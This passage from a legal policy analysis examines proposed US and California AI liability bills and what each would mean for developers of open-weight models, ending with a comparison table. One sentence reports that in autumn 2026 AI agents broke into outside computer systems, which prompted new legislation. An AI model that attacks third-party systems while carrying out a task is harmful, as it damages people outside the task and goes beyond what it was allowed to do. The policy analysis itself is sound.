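A model card could also affect liability here. If the developer specifies what its model is for, a deployer that intentionally uses it for something else and thereby causes harm becomes liable as a developer. If the card doesn't specify a use, the court infers the intended use from the developer's target market and how it distributed the model. A card that ruled out companion apps would give the subscriber a firmer claim against the app company. The developer could still be liable, since strict liability extends to foreseeable misuse.

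The bill's rule for dividing damages is unclear. Where both companies contributed to the harm, each is "jointly and severally liable" for the portion its own conduct caused. The quoted phrase suggests joint liability, but a court could give more weight to the words about each company's portion. The developer with 25% of the fault would then owe $250,000 of the subscriber's $1 million, as it would under several liability.

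If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can be liable in its place, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. An American robotics firm that used a model from an obscure foreign laboratory might then be liable for the laboratory's mistakes. This gives deployers a reason to prefer models from developers that can pay damages and avoid many models made by volunteers.

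Foreign developers would also have to name an agent, a permanent resident of the United States who could receive legal papers, before making a product available there. Alibaba could do this easily, but a student in Jakarta who uploads a derivative model probably would not know about the rule. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a developer that ignored the rule, but a court order would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

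The bill would restrict disclaimers more than existing law does. A developer could not use a contract or terms and conditions to waive an injured person's rights or unreasonably limit the developer's own liability, and any such clause would be unenforceable. Federal and state attorneys general could sue over the clause itself. Nearly every open-source licence contains an "as is" clause, so courts would soon have to decide when it is unreasonable for a developer who charges nothing to limit its liability. They would also have to decide whether the ban applies to indemnities like NVIDIA's, in which the user promises to cover the company's losses.

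The bill has no exemption for open weights, non-commercial releases or small developers. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm or the release came earlier. A company that sells hosted access could respond by changing its model, but a developer that released weights in 2024 could not change the copies other people already have and may still be using carelessly.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. A narrower and stronger criticism, for open models, is that the Act takes most of its rules from the sale of finished goods. A developer that gives a model away can already owe a duty of reasonable care. The Act would add strict liability, with an alteration defence that the developer could seldom use.

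### Drafts that create a duty of care

Two other Senate proposals would write a duty of care into federal law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under their proposal, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by 14 September 2026.

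Neither the subscriber's injury nor the neighbour's is a catastrophe in this sense, so the new duty would probably not help either of them. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could hurt their cases. Ordinary negligence claims would continue if the final wording covered only statutes written for AI. But if it also covered tort claims about how a company trained or released a model, people with ordinary injuries could lose their existing claims and gain nothing in return.

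Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose complaint about Gemma led Google to remove it from a public website, has drafted a broader bill, the Trump America AI Act. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*, it would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. It would override some state AI rules but let states give people greater protection. The duty to prevent foreseeable harm would cover the app case. Because deployers would share that duty, a jury could weigh the developer's model card against the app company's decision to ignore it.

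Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after the draft took effect. Section 230 is the federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Its repeal may matter more to the neighbour than the duty on developers, because the social media platform is the only company in her case that she can be sure of identifying, and it could have limited the spread of the images.

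### Agents and frontier models

AI agents are systems that act with some independence, for example by running commands on a computer. In autumn 2026, after agents had broken into outside computer systems, legislators turned to harm that AI systems do to third parties while carrying out tasks. Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill under which agents' developers and operators could both face criminal and civil liability for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

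On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers and deals with harm caused by developers' agents. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its aim as helping people harmed by emerging AI systems recover damages.

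A model card's warnings do little for a company when someone else's agent attacks its servers, because the company never chose the model and had no reason to read the card. Warnings could still affect how responsibility is divided between the developer and the operator, for example if the card advised running the agent without internet access and the operator connected it anyway. Hawley and Murphy's bill names operators as well as developers, which suits open weights fairly well because the operator of a downloaded agent is often the only person who can stop it.

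The SAFE AI Act would cover much more than liability. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers, and describes the bill as a minimum standard that states could build on. The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

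In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

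That last rule could be important for open weights. A developer that hosts its model can tell which model acted and usually knows how it has changed. With published weights, the rule's scope depends on whether a copy retrained by a stranger is still the developer's model, and on whose intentions count. If a stranger trains an agent to attack computers and it does, the stranger intended the attack but the developer did not. A rule limited to what the original weights do without such retraining would be much easier to defend than one covering every model derived from them. The neighbour would have difficulty under either version, since the image model did exactly what its user wanted.

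Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act with two other bills that would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

Powers over release matter most for open weights because nobody can recall them. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) summarises the July version of Trahan's bill, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could end access to a hosted model, but for an open model it would only stop new downloads from the developer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to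 come into force, and a developer could publish several generations of weights in that time.

The July text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This restricts the marginal-risk argument, in which a developer says that its release adds little to what people can already do. A developer could cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's open model. At least for dangerous information, this addresses the problem of developers who each justify a release by citing the others.

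The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, has drafted stricter bills for states to adopt. Its *Strict Liability Model Bill* (2026) would treat developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category that American courts apply to blasting with explosives. Someone who blasts is generally liable for the damage even if they posted warnings. The bill imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, so it would not cover the app case. The institute's separate *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026) defines a "substantial alteration" as a change by someone else that, among other things, materially alters the model. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, it starts from the change's effect on the model.

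### SB 1047 and the open-source objection

California legislators have argued about altered models before, over SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill had passed the state Senate 32 to 1 by June 2024, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

The early version of SB 1047 placed all the requirements for a derivative model on the developer who trained the original. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* explained that someone who adapted an existing model had to do nothing, but noted that the bill needed to be clearer about when an altered model stopped being a derivative. This approach favored small companies that fine-tuned other people's models over anyone who published a large one.

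Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", since nobody can foresee every harm. The amendments also addressed fine-tuning, but the original developer's duty still extended to derivative models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Open-source developers objected above all that they could not control what strangers did with their models. LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill* reports that AI developers and their investors called the liability unreasonable for people who sought no profit. Wiener answered that the bill was aimed at huge models. That was a good answer for hobbyists, because when the *Q and A* appeared, the only open model near the threshold was one Meta had not yet released.

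The bill placed no duty on volunteers who adapt Meta's biggest models, but they would have lost those models if Meta had stopped publishing them to avoid liability. Reason magazine predicted this kind of retreat and complained that the bill gave no concrete guidance on which guardrails would be enough.

Reasonable care is a vague standard for every business, but companies that make ladders or drugs can rely on decades of trade practice and court decisions, while developers of open weights have very little of either. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by listing precautions that normally suffice, such as testing how a model behaves after an attacker has fine-tuned it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss without any such law.

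A draft of another California bill, SB 1000, would make companies that license a generative AI system require licensees to keep it compliant with the law and reserve the right to revoke their permission. A company that learned an identifiable licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied would have 72 hours to revoke that licensee's permission. A coalition led by GitHub objected to this rule, and some critics call it incompatible with open-source licensing. It does conflict with irrevocable terms like those of NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement.

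*SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a blog post, argues that the rule is less alarming than its reputation suggests, partly because it applies only to licensees that the developer can identify. Most downloaders are anonymous, so the rule would seldom require a developer to act and would seldom protect anyone. The post describes a greater risk from hosting sites, whose lawyers may block whole categories of uploads, or whole places, because checking each model would take too much work.

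The open-source objection is strongest against the AI LEAD Act, which applies to developers of every size and includes a defence for altered models, though few developers could use it. The objection is weaker against bills limited to the most advanced models, whose developers can usually afford tests and insurance. It is weakest against laws that require only reasonable precautions before release, since the developer still controls the model at that point.

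The table shows what each main proposal would mean for a developer that publishes weights. Some entries are inferences from a proposal's general terms.

| Measure | Effect of a good model card | Altered models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Helps earn protection when licensed professionals use the system | The original card may not describe a retrained model | Most useful where a hospital or similar body runs the model |
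| Ball's certification scheme | One thing a certifier could examine | Protection from claims over customers' misuse | A certifier could require staged release or default filters |
| AI LEAD Act | Answers the warning claim only; factual statements may count as warranties | Defence to strict liability only for changes the developer neither authorised nor anticipated | No exemption |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | At most, evidence of care | No text published by mid-September 2026 | Government could block some releases |
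| Trump America AI Act draft | Evidence of care towards foreseeable victims | Deployers owe a duty too | Duty would turn on foreseeable harm |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Little help against a claim by a hacked third party | Operators can be liable as well as developers | Someone running a downloaded agent could be its operator |
| CLAIM Act draft | Little help against third parties, who never see it | Depends on whether an altered agent is still the developer's | Same question for every downloaded copy |
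| SAFE AI Act draft | No substitute for meeting federal standards | Depends on whether a retrained copy is still the developer's model | Testing, and possibly a block, before deployment |
| Future of Life Institute model bills | No defence to strict liability for catastrophic harm | The product liability bill defines "substantial alteration" by others | Under the strict liability bill, release is itself abnormally dangerous |
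| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Not enough without reasonable care | Original developer's duty extended to derivatives | Size threshold left out nearly all open models of the time |
| SB 1000 draft | No effect on the duty to revoke | Developer must cut off a known non-compliant licensee within 72 hours | Conflicts with irrevocable licences |
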